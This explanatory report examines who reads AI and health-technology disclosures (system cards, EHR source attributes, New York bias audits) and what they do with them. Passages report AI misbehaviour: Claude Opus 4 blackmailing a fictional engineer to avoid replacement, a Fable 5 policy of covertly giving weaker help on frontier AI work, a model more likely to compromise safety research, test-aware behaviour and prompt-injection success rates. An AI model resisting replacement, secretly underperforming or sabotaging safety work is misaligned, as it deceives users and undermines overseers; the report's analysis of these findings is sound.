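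According to Nonalgorithmic, the agency acknowledged that transparency had value but gave three reasons for repeal: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. The blog objects that many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review, leaving only the discrimination rule. That rule requires hospitals to find out what goes into their tools, and the repeal removes one of the easier ways to do so.

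The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) describes how hospitals and clinicians had also complained that the repeal would leave them to vet AI by themselves. Other commenters made a similar complaint about the deregulation as a whole, and feared that developers would remove features and then sell them as extras. The agency replied that customers were probably paying for these features already, and that separate charges would at least let them see what each one cost. It expected developers to spend their savings on innovation rather than on lowering prices.

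This is a reasonable answer about who pays, but it doesn't show whether hospital committees were reading the cards. The official savings estimate doesn't show that either. The estimate is $1.55 billion for the whole rule, the present value of $108.1 million a year continuing indefinitely from 2027. Because it covers all the changes to certification, it can't be compared with the $3 billion the agency had once expected from better sepsis tools.

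The EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that the agency had adopted several of its recommendations. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in its next set of rules.

The repeal creates a better test of demand than the agency had. A hospital that relied on the attributes can now write them into its purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. If many large hospitals do so, and keep insisting when a vendor asks for more money, they probably found the information useful. If few do, the agency's view will look stronger. Contracts from small hospitals would be harder to interpret, because these hospitals may want the information but lack the bargaining power to get it. A researcher could compare contracts from 2025 and 2027, though hospitals don't usually publish them.

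### Bias audits for job applicants

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the previous year, and must post a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

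The audit compares how often the tool favours different groups, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool passes 60 of every 100 men and 45 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 45/60, or 0.75. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

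For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators go through the websites of 391 employers to see what an applicant would find. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (fewer than 5%) and notices about the use of automated tools from 13.

The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, so the more than 95% of employers that hadn't posted an audit were not necessarily breaking it. Under the city's rules, an employer is covered if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human decision. A company whose recruiters look at a score alongside a CV can decide that it is exempt, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. The share of covered employers that had posted audits could therefore be anywhere from about 4.6%, if all 391 were using covered tools,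 to 100%, if only the 18 that posted audits were. Nothing on the websites shows where in that range the true share lies, and this is what Wright and colleagues mean by "null compliance".

The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but an employer that gets a bad result can also stop using the tool, or decide that the law doesn't apply to it, and post nothing. Suppose 100 employers commission audits. All 60 that get good results publish them, but only two of the 40 that get bad results do. A reader would find 62 audits, 97% of them good, although 40% of the tools had done badly.

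The students also found the documents hard to reach and to use. This is useful evidence about access, but the students had been assigned to look. A real applicant is less likely to search a company's website for a statistical table, so the study probably overstates how many applicants would find one. It didn't measure how many real applicants had read an audit.

Even an applicant who found an audit could have done little with it. An impact ratio describes groups and can't show whether the tool treated a particular person unfairly. The auditor may also have pooled data from several employers that use the same tool, so the ratio might not describe the employer in question. Notices must explain how to ask for a different assessment, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Otherwise the applicant can only apply elsewhere, which means giving up a chance at the job, and most other employers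 have posted no ratios to compare.

### What the regulator did with the audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Unlike an applicant, it can compare many employers and penalise those that ignore the rules. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement record in a December 2025 report.

The department relied mainly on complaints, and had received only two about automated hiring tools. When the Comptroller's auditors made test calls about such tools to 311, the city's general helpline, 75% weren't routed correctly. This is a serious fault, but it probably doesn't explain why there were so few complaints. Even if three-quarters of genuine callers were misrouted too, two complaints would imply only about eight attempts in a city with millions of workers. More likely, applicants seldom know that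 a tool has assessed them, especially when an employer breaks the law by not posting a notice.

The department had also looked at 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These were only potential because of the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers, but the gap still suggests that the department's checks were weak.

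So the department made some use of the requirement to publish, but very little use of what the audits contained. This is partly because the law lets it penalise an employer for a missing audit or notice but gives it no power to act on a bad ratio, so reading the audits closely would give officials little more to enforce. This resembles the pattern Michael Power described in auditing, except that the department didn't check even the paperwork very thoroughly.

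The audits may still have influenced the companies that commissioned them. A vendor could have fixed a biased tool before the audit was published, or an employer could have stopped using one. Such changes and selective posting would explain the high published ratios equally well, and telling them apart would require the auditors' unpublished results.

### What the readers could do

| | Health-record source attributes | New York bias audits |
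| --- | --- | --- |
| Who was meant to read them | Clinicians, and hospitals deciding whether to adopt a tool | Job applicants, with a city department enforcing publication |
| What those readers could do | A hospital could reject, restrict or test a tool; a clinician could discount an alert | An applicant could ask for another assessment, complain or apply elsewhere; the department could penalise missing documents |
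| What anyone measured | Developers reported that most clinicians didn't engage; nobody published a count | Students tested whether they could find the documents; state auditors tested the department's checks |
| What remained unknown | Whether purchasing committees used them | Whether real applicants read them, and how many employers the law covered |

Hospital purchasing committees were better placed to act on disclosures than job applicants were. A committee has staff, a choice between products and the authority to refuse one. An applicant has none of these, although some can apply for another job. If disclosure works by informing a decision the reader is already making, the source attributes required by the hospital rule had a reasonable chance of working and the bias audits had a poor one, at least with applicants, their main audience.

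The New York mandate was checked more thoroughly than the federal one. Researchers in New York defined a sample, looked at every employer in it and published what they found, while the federal agency drew its conclusion from developers' reports and a lack of published studies. The evidence that applicants got little from the audits is therefore stronger than the evidence that hospitals got nothing from the cards.

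Frontier system cards are easier to find than most of the New York audits, and a bank or hospital choosing a model is more like the purchasing committee than the job applicant. But a developer could miss the most important use of its cards if it only counted how often people open them. The buyer's records are more informative because they can show what its staff asked the vendor and which terms they changed afterwards.

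## Analysts, journalists and raters who read system cards for others

Some people publish detailed work about frontier system cards, so they certainly read them. These intermediaries include academics, bloggers and a panel that grades AI companies.

Analysts, journalists and raters are almost the only system card readers outsiders can observe. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish download or page-view counts for its cards. Writing about the Claude Opus 4 card in May 2025, the software developer Simon Willison linked straight to the PDF because there didn't seem to be a web page for it. Citation databases count some academic references to cards, but a researcher may cite a card only to identify the model used in an experiment. A copy of the Hacker News discussion of the Fable 5 card shows 168 points, which are votes people can cast without opening the card.

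### Grades for companies

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators. The institute is a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it wants the grades to put "reputational pressure" on companies to improve. The institute collected evidence from model cards, research papers and test results, and surveyed the companies. Each expert graded six areas, and the institute averaged the grades.

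A grading sheet from the winter 2025 edition shows how closely the Future of Life Institute read the cards. On deception and related risks, the institute cited 65 pages of Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, six pages of OpenAI's for GPT-5, and two pages each of Google's and xAI's. On biological and chemical weapons, it noted that Meta mentioned testing Llama 4 but did not disclose the methods or scope.

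These are the overall grades from July 2026, with the two areas closest to the contents of a system card:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D | No |
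| xAI | F | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | F | D- | No |

The four companies that didn't answer the survey took the bottom four places. The experts could grade only what they could see, so a company that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing would look much like one that doesn't test. Still, these four may well be the least careful. The experts also chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out how much a better system card would raise a company's grade.

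It is hard to tell whether the pressure works. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and the institute credited it with a more detailed safety framework. But the institute noted that several companies had updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so the deadlines, rather than the index, could explain Meta's improvement. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index's framework didn't suit its approach to developing models.

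News coverage adds another layer between the card and the reader. The AFP story, which NDTV carried as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, swapped two companies' ranks, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. It also said that all nine companies were failing to combat "existential" threats, although three had received a D or D+ in that area rather than an F. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with weakened promises to pause development, which came from the companies' safety policies rather than their cards. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), written for business readers, passed on the important caveat that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

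### Checking the argument

Academics have read individual cards more critically. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the Fable 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, without testing the models. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's own testing software, very large amounts of computing power, or settings that customers can't use. The researchers found similar practices at other companies, and said Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google on how its models compared with competitors'.

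The Simula researchers' most serious criticism was that Anthropic had reported setbacks inconspicuously beneath a reassuring headline. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The Simula researchers also identified weaker resistance to prompt injection and poorer handling of self-harm.

This is only partly fair. Anthropic disclosed "some regressions" on suicide and self-harm in the card's executive summary. On prompt injection, it called the model broadly comparable to two recent ones and highlighted its record result on one outside test. But the executive summary leaves out the sevenfold increase and describes the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. Simula's own web summary gives the ratio but not the rates. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and a rise from 10% to 70% are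 both sevenfold, but the second would worry a reader far more.

In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada and Université Côte d'Azur in France analyzed OpenAI's GPT-5 card sentence by sentence. Engineers normally state what a system must do and then show evidence that it does. OpenAI's card has claims and evidence but no list of requirements, so the researchers tried to reconstruct one. Two of them identified the claims and worked out which requirement each was meant to satisfy. They settled the results with a third expert, and the meetings on the claims alone took about ten hours.

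The researchers found 74 claims and traced them to 22 requirements. The requirement on chemical and biological capabilities had 29 claims supporting it. The fairness requirement had one, a single benchmark result, and OpenAI didn't define fairness. On emotional dependence on the chatbot, OpenAI said it intended to do more research, and the researchers found no evidence in the card to support the claim.

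Khuu and colleagues then drew diagrams linking each conclusion to the method and evidence behind it. The diagrams showed that OpenAI treated chemical and biological risks under one heading but had much less evidence for chemical risks. Half of the evidence for the combined requirement concerned safeguards, so if those failed, much of the argument would fail too. A reader going through the card from start to finish could easily miss this.

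The reconstruction also shows how experts can misread a card. It includes a requirement that GPT-5 have little or no chemical or biological capability, although OpenAI had classified the model as highly capable in this area and was therefore relying on safeguards. Another requirement is that GPT-5 "maximize its self-improvement capabilities" within a defined scope, which reverses the purpose of the test, because OpenAI monitors self-improvement as a possible danger. Three specialists made these mistakes after weeks of work, so a purchasing manager with only an afternoon to read the card could make them too.

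### Where close readers get stuck

Bloggers often judge a card by the standards of their own field. In the Claude Opus 4 card, Anthropic reported that its safeguards helped the model resist 89% of prompt-injection attacks. Willison pointed out that about one attack in ten still got through, and that in application security even 99% would be a failing grade. He also noticed that, without the safeguards, Opus 4 had done slightly worse than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Both points relied only on public information, but a reader without a background in software security might have taken 89% for a good score.

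These readers are increasingly short of time. Mowshowitz admitted skipping various things in the 319 pages on Fable 5. By September, cards were coming so often that his review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* concentrated on what had changed. This is a sensible way to save time, but a weak argument that developers repeat from card to card may get less attention each time.

Comparing developers is harder still. For *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 cards totalling about 476,000 words, which would take 33 hours to read at 240 words a minute. They wanted to fit the most useful parts of each release onto something the size of a Pokémon card. Like the people Reuel and colleagues interviewed, they found scores hard to compare, because companies often run different tests, or use different versions, tools or settings for the same test. On some familiar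 tests, most models now score near the maximum, so small differences mean little. Campsie and colleagues also point out that models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which readers can't correct for.

Other reviewers found that model cards left out much of what they were looking for. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) checked ten model cards on Hugging Face against 43 ethical requirements, drawn mostly from published guidelines. The five cards that earlier studies had praised covered 13 of the requirements between them, and the five for models trending on the site covered 11. None of the ten explained how users could interpret the model's decisions, and only one reported on an audit.

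Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that developers may see model cards merely as marketing tools. That would fit the emphasis on capabilities, but developers short of time might leave out the same things, and the researchers didn't interview any. Their sample also contained no long frontier system cards, which devote far more space to safety. For frontier models, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that results on responsible-AI benchmarks were still rare, and that transparency declined in 2025 after improving the year before.

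### The blackmail test

One widely reported finding from the Claude Opus 4 system card shows what press coverage can leave out. In the test, Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that another AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared its values, and more often when they implied that it didn't.

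Anthropic also wrote in the card that the model generally preferred ethical ways of preserving itself. It said such extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final version, though more common than in earlier models. The 84% figure comes from a scenario the testers built to bring out the behaviour.

TechCrunch reported the blackmail test on the day of release, May 22, 2025. Its first paragraph, reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic's New AI Model Turns To Blackmail*, said that the model "frequently tries to blackmail developers" when they threaten to replace it and give it sensitive information about the engineers responsible. The second paragraph mentioned the fictional company and the instruction about long-term consequences, but a reader who stopped after the first might have thought Claude was threatening Anthropic's own staff.

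Other outlets also opened dramatically and gave the conditions further down. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) began with the model's ability to "attempt to blackmail humans when faced with shutdown". Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* said that the model "isn't afraid to use" blackmail, then explained that the emails were fabricated. The headline *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) did not mention that the engineer was invented, though the summary beneath it called the test fictional. The first sentence of BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* was more careful, saying the model was "sometimes willing" to use blackmail.

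*New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (Shibu, 2025), an article for *Entrepreneur*, distorted the result most. Its headline applied the result to any reader who tried to shut the model down, but Anthropic hadn't measured how likely blackmail was across all shutdowns. It could be very unlikely. If the model blackmailed people in 84% of shutdowns that matched the test and never otherwise, and one shutdown in 10,000 matched, the overall chance of blackmail would be 0.0084%.

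Shibu also told readers that the model would email the authorities if it detected harmful prompts. According to Anthropic, the model did this when it saw egregious wrongdoing by its users, had access to a command line, and had instructions such as "take initiative".

A month later, Fortune (2025) described the experiment much better, calling it "highly engineered" and explaining that the model had only two real options, to accept replacement or attempt blackmail. By then Anthropic had published a fuller study. Willison reported in *Agentic Misalignment* that the company had tested 16 models and stressed that the problem wasn't unique to its own. The study came after heavy press attention, but Anthropic may already have been planning it, so the timing is weak evidence that the coverage led the company to expand on its card.

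The coverage probably led to some conceptual use, since readers could learn from it that an AI agent with access to email might act against the people it works for, which is true and useful. But readers who concluded that Claude would probably blackmail them were mistaken.

### A reversal in two days

There is much better evidence that a developer changed course in June 2026. In the first version of the Fable 5 card, Anthropic disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker help with building frontier language models, without telling the user. The company was worried about speeding up other developers whose safeguards might be worse than its own. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

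A commenter on Hacker News quoted the passage less than an hour after somebody posted the card there. The next day, Willison (2026) reprinted it at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* and credited the writer Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the approach "shockingly hostile", according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*.

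Anthropic quickly backed down. It told Wired that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and promised to make the safeguard visible. On June 11, two days after the release, it published a revised card with a list of changes. Anthropic would now send flagged requests to an Opus model and tell the user. According to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company explained that hidden safeguards had let it release the model quickly with few false alarms. Visible ones take longer to get right because users can probe them for weaknesses.

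This is a clear case of outside readers changing a developer's conduct. The timing supports this, Anthropic apologised publicly, and it changed the product as well as the description. But many of the critics were AI researchers whose own work the safeguard could have affected, so they had an unusually strong reason to object. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, which Willison had wanted it to drop.

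The complaint about Anthropic's policy spread more widely than the correction. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* and Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power* both described the original policy as secretly sending requests to a weaker model, although Anthropic had written that Fable would not switch models. Simula's summary, published after the reversal and while a US government order had closed the models, criticises the hidden safeguard without mentioning that Anthropic had changed it. As late as November 27, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* reported the abandoned policy as still in force.

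Anthropic has made other corrections that are harder to credit to critics. When it corrected the Eleos findings in the Mythos Preview card, it also removed a quotation from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6. The June 11 revision of the Fable 5 card also fixed figures labeled with the wrong model's name. Anthropic doesn't say who found these mistakes, and its own staff could have found them.

### Does criticism improve a developer's reasoning?

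Some supporters of outside scrutiny argue that a developer's staff could sincerely believe a model is safe on flimsy evidence, and that an outsider might notice that a conclusion doesn't follow or that a result has another explanation. They add that staff who expected such criticism would have a reason to take more care. If staff ignored the criticism, the critics could still warn everyone else to rely on the card less.

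The Fable 5 reversal gives this argument only limited support. Critics got Anthropic to admit that it had misjudged how to treat its users. They didn't find a flaw in its assessment of what the model could do, and Anthropic still thought that helping other developers build powerful models was risky. There appears to be no public case of a developer changing a risk rating because an outside reader found a flaw in the reasoning behind it.

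Such cases could exist unseen, because a developer might quietly improve its next card. To look for them, a researcher could list the weaknesses in a card, mark the ones that outsiders had publicly criticised, and check which ones the developer fixed in the next card. If it fixed 40% of the criticised weaknesses and 15% of the others, criticism would be a plausible reason for the difference, but not a proven one, since critics may pick the weaknesses that are also most obvious to the developer.

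Scrutiny could also make developers less open. Critics attacked Anthropic for the hidden safeguard, which users might never have noticed if the card hadn't described it. The early blackmail headlines were about Claude because Anthropic had published the test, even though other companies' models turned out to have the same problem. A developer could reasonably conclude that it's safer to publish less. Critics can weaken that incentive by being at least as hard on companies that disclose very little, as the AI Safety Index does to some extent by giving those companies its lowest grades.

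## Regulators, legislators and courts: what the public record shows

Unlike bloggers and academics, regulators and courts can fine a developer or order it to hand over internal records. Since 2025, new laws have given several authorities a reason to read what developers write about their models. Official letters, legal complaints and ministers' statements show which documents officials cited, and sometimes what they did next.

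### Where the reports go

In the European Union, companies that provide general-purpose AI models have had legal duties since August 2, 2025. They can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers that follow the code's safety and security chapter send a model report to the European Commission's AI Office before releasing one of the most advanced models. The report describes the model, the risk assessment and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X (for its AI arm, xAI) signed only the safety and security chapter, so it is also committed to sending model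 reports. Meta has not signed the code.

A model report can share a lot of material with a system card, but they are different documents. The code provides for a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, so outsiders may never see most of a report.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies on publication. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, major developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they will prevent catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. They may not make misleading statements about their compliance with it. They must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and may include it in a system card, so a card can be a legal document in California. But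 developers only have to post the report online, so the state's attorney general, who enforces the law, gets the same version as the public and has no fixed occasion to read it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the act's frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. The reports must include the results of the developer's risk assessments and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. The original act would have let the state's attorney general see an unredacted safety protocol. In the final version, a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives developers' reports instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety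 Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

| Authority | What developers owe | What the authority can do | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Office | A model report sent to the office, if they follow the code | Demand documents and access to models, require fixes, seek a restriction or recall | Enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
| California Attorney General | A framework and transparency reports, published online | Sue for civil penalties | Law in force since January 2026 |
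| New York's new office | Much the same documents as in California | Write detailed rules and enforce the act | Law not yet in force |

AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* reports that the amendments cut fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The department's power to write rules may matter more than the fines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls this power broad, and the department could use it to ask for the details that evaluators told Staufer and colleagues were missing from published reports.

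### Enough people to read, fewer to check

Of the three, only the AI Office appears to have a published staffing figure. It had 140 staff in the first half of 2026, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate for enforcement. Pour Demain wanted at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

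Forty people are more than enough to read the reports. In about a working week, one person could read the 22 cards that Campsie and colleagues collected. Checking the cards takes far longer, because someone has to get access to the model, rebuild the test and work out why the result differs. If the AI Office is short of staff, it will probably still read the reports but accept more of their claims without checking them.

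The office also prefers to hold a "technical compliance dialogue" before it uses its formal powers, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In these dialogues, officials ask a developer about its methods and raise concerns. The European Commission says the office has held them and received information from developers since 2025, to improve how developers assess and reduce risks. This could be a very effective way to use a model report, because an official might spot a weak test and get the developer to repeat it without having to threaten a fine. But the dialogues are private, and the Commission doesn't appear to have published an example of a developer changing something as a result.

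California Attorney General Bonta and eight lawyers from his office signed the November 2026 suit against OpenAI. This gives a rough idea of how many lawyers one large case requires, but not of how many people, if any, read transparency reports when no case is under way.

### The report Google hadn't published

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model, but did not publish a card with it. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, identified three promises that Google appeared to have broken. Google had promised the White House in July 2023 that it would publish a report for every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art. It made similar commitments under a G7 code that October and at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024.

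Google DeepMind told the two reporters on April 2 that the model had been tested before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later the company had not published the report, and it had not answered when asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. Google published a short card in mid-April and a longer one at the end of the month.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The letter can't have prompted Google to publish the card, which had been public for four months. Press questions might have led Google to publish it sooner, but the company had already said that a report was coming.

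This case is closest to symbolic use, though it doesn't fit any of the three kinds of use well because there was no card to read for several weeks. PauseAI wants to halt development of the most powerful models, and Google's missed deadline gave it a simple grievance that politicians of several parties could endorse. Some of those politicians may have had no strong view until they learned that Google was late, in which case the missing card did change what they thought.

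A missing card is also easy to protest because anyone can check whether a company has published one. Nolan and Kahn mention that critics had found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short and thin on detail, but readers need some idea of what a good report would contain before they can agree.

Google faced no penalty because all three promises were voluntary. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology said at the time that if developers kept falling short, lawmakers would have to write transparency requirements that developers couldn't shirk. California has since done this, and its law now requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model there.

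### A dispute over two words

In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, in what could have become the law's first test. The group based its argument on a close reading of two OpenAI documents.

SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. When a model's cybersecurity risk is high, the framework calls for special safeguards to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the first to reach the "high" category. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, could find no sign that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place before releasing the model.

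OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, it had written that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had shown no such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts agreed. But Nolan reports that OpenAI also called the framework's wording ambiguous and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

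The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led other models on benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had also read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

The critics have a good point about the order of events. SB 53 holds a developer to safety rules it writes itself, so a great deal depends on who interprets them. If the developer can settle an unclear sentence in its own favour in the card for the model in question, the framework doesn't bind it much. Still, companies do write careless sentences, and OpenAI's staff may always have meant the narrower rule. A state investigator, unlike a reader of the card, could demand emails and meeting notes from before the release, which could show whether they did.

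The Midas Project used the card instrumentally, comparing what OpenAI had promised with what it disclosed at release. It would have had much less evidence if OpenAI had published neither. OpenAI then used the same card in its defence. It isn't clear what the attorney general's office did with the complaint. The office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public action appears to have followed.

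### Mythos and the banks

The strongest official reaction to a frontier model came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. It withheld the model from general release and offered it to selected technology and security companies so they could fix the flaws first. Computing's *UK regulators set sights on Anthropic’s Mythos* gives one example, a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

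Most finance ministers and central bankers attending the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in Washington had expected to talk about the conflict in the Middle East, but concern about Mythos dominated their discussions, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, a group of global regulators, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us" and said regulators would have to assess the threat quickly.

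In Britain, the Bank of England, the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and the National Cyber Security Centre began urgent talks with major banks through an existing group. Its members include eight of the country's largest banks, four providers of financial infrastructure and two insurers. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* adds that the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve reportedly summoned the heads of large American banks to emergency meetings.

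It's much harder to say which document influenced them, if any did. Anthropic published a system card, but it also made an announcement and declined to sell the model widely. That meant giving up revenue, which a central banker can recognise as a sign of serious concern without reading any test results. Some people certainly read the card. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, cites a passage in which Anthropic called it "alarming" that the world was heading for superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. Bailey's remarks were about cyber security, which Anthropic had stressed everywhere, so they don't show that he or his staff had read the card.

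There is better evidence that officials used the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, publicly cited its finding that Mythos was "the most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber". City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* also reports that Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's whole cyber range, a simulated network that models try to get through. Because a government body ran the test, the minister didn't need to rely on Anthropic's own claims.

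The institute's conclusion was narrower than much of the alarm. Raconteur's *UK regulators and banks to hold urgent meeting* quotes its finding that Mythos could attack small and weakly defended company systems on its own, once somebody had gained access to the network. The institute did not suggest that the model could break into well-defended systems. A large bank is presumably well defended, but some of its suppliers may not be, so a supervisor who had read the finding carefully might have worried more about the suppliers. The public accounts don't reveal whether the meetings discussed them.

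This looks like conceptual use of the institute's tests, since they helped ministers and supervisors understand a risk that few had been discussing a month earlier. The decision to call the meetings could be instrumental use, but officials began talking within days of Anthropic's announcement and might well have met without the tests. Mythos also prompted the question to the Commission whose answer gave the AI Office's staffing figure. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, noted in that answer that from August companies would have to comply with the office's requests for information and, where necessary, access to their models.

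### Two scores for one model

Lawyers have made the most precise use of a system card in the public record. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o. His family sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* relies mostly on Adam's chat logs and on press reports of a rushed launch, but it also cites the system card for GPT-5, which OpenAI had published 19 days before the filing.

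In that card, OpenAI reported two sets of results for GPT-4o, the older model. One test gave the model a single harmful request at a time, and GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions. The other test used conversations with several rounds of messages, and GPT-4o scored 73.5%, failing more than a quarter of the time.

The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI built GPT-4o for long conversations but had tested its safety almost entirely with isolated questions, and so produced an "illusion of perfect safety scores". OpenAI presumably included the older model in the card for comparison with the new one, but this gave the family a figure to set against the perfect score.

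The two scores show how GPT-4o did when OpenAI reported on it in August 2025, but they don't establish which tests the company ran before it released the model in May 2024. The lawyers write only that the card "suggests" this. The conversations in the harder test may also have differed in more than length, so the gap between the scores doesn't isolate the effect of a long conversation. The gap could understate that effect for someone like Adam, who, according to the complaint, eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day with ChatGPT.

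On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* repeats the argument from the card and adds this admission. The post is stronger evidence for the main point, that long conversations weaken the safeguards, because OpenAI states it there directly, but only the card includes a number.

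The family would very likely have sued without the card, so its role in the decision to sue was symbolic. But the card did affect what the lawyers put before the court, because they made a specific allegation about testing that they could not have made in the same form a month earlier. The card came out nearly four months after Adam's death, too late to have warned his parents.

### Proof that a company knew

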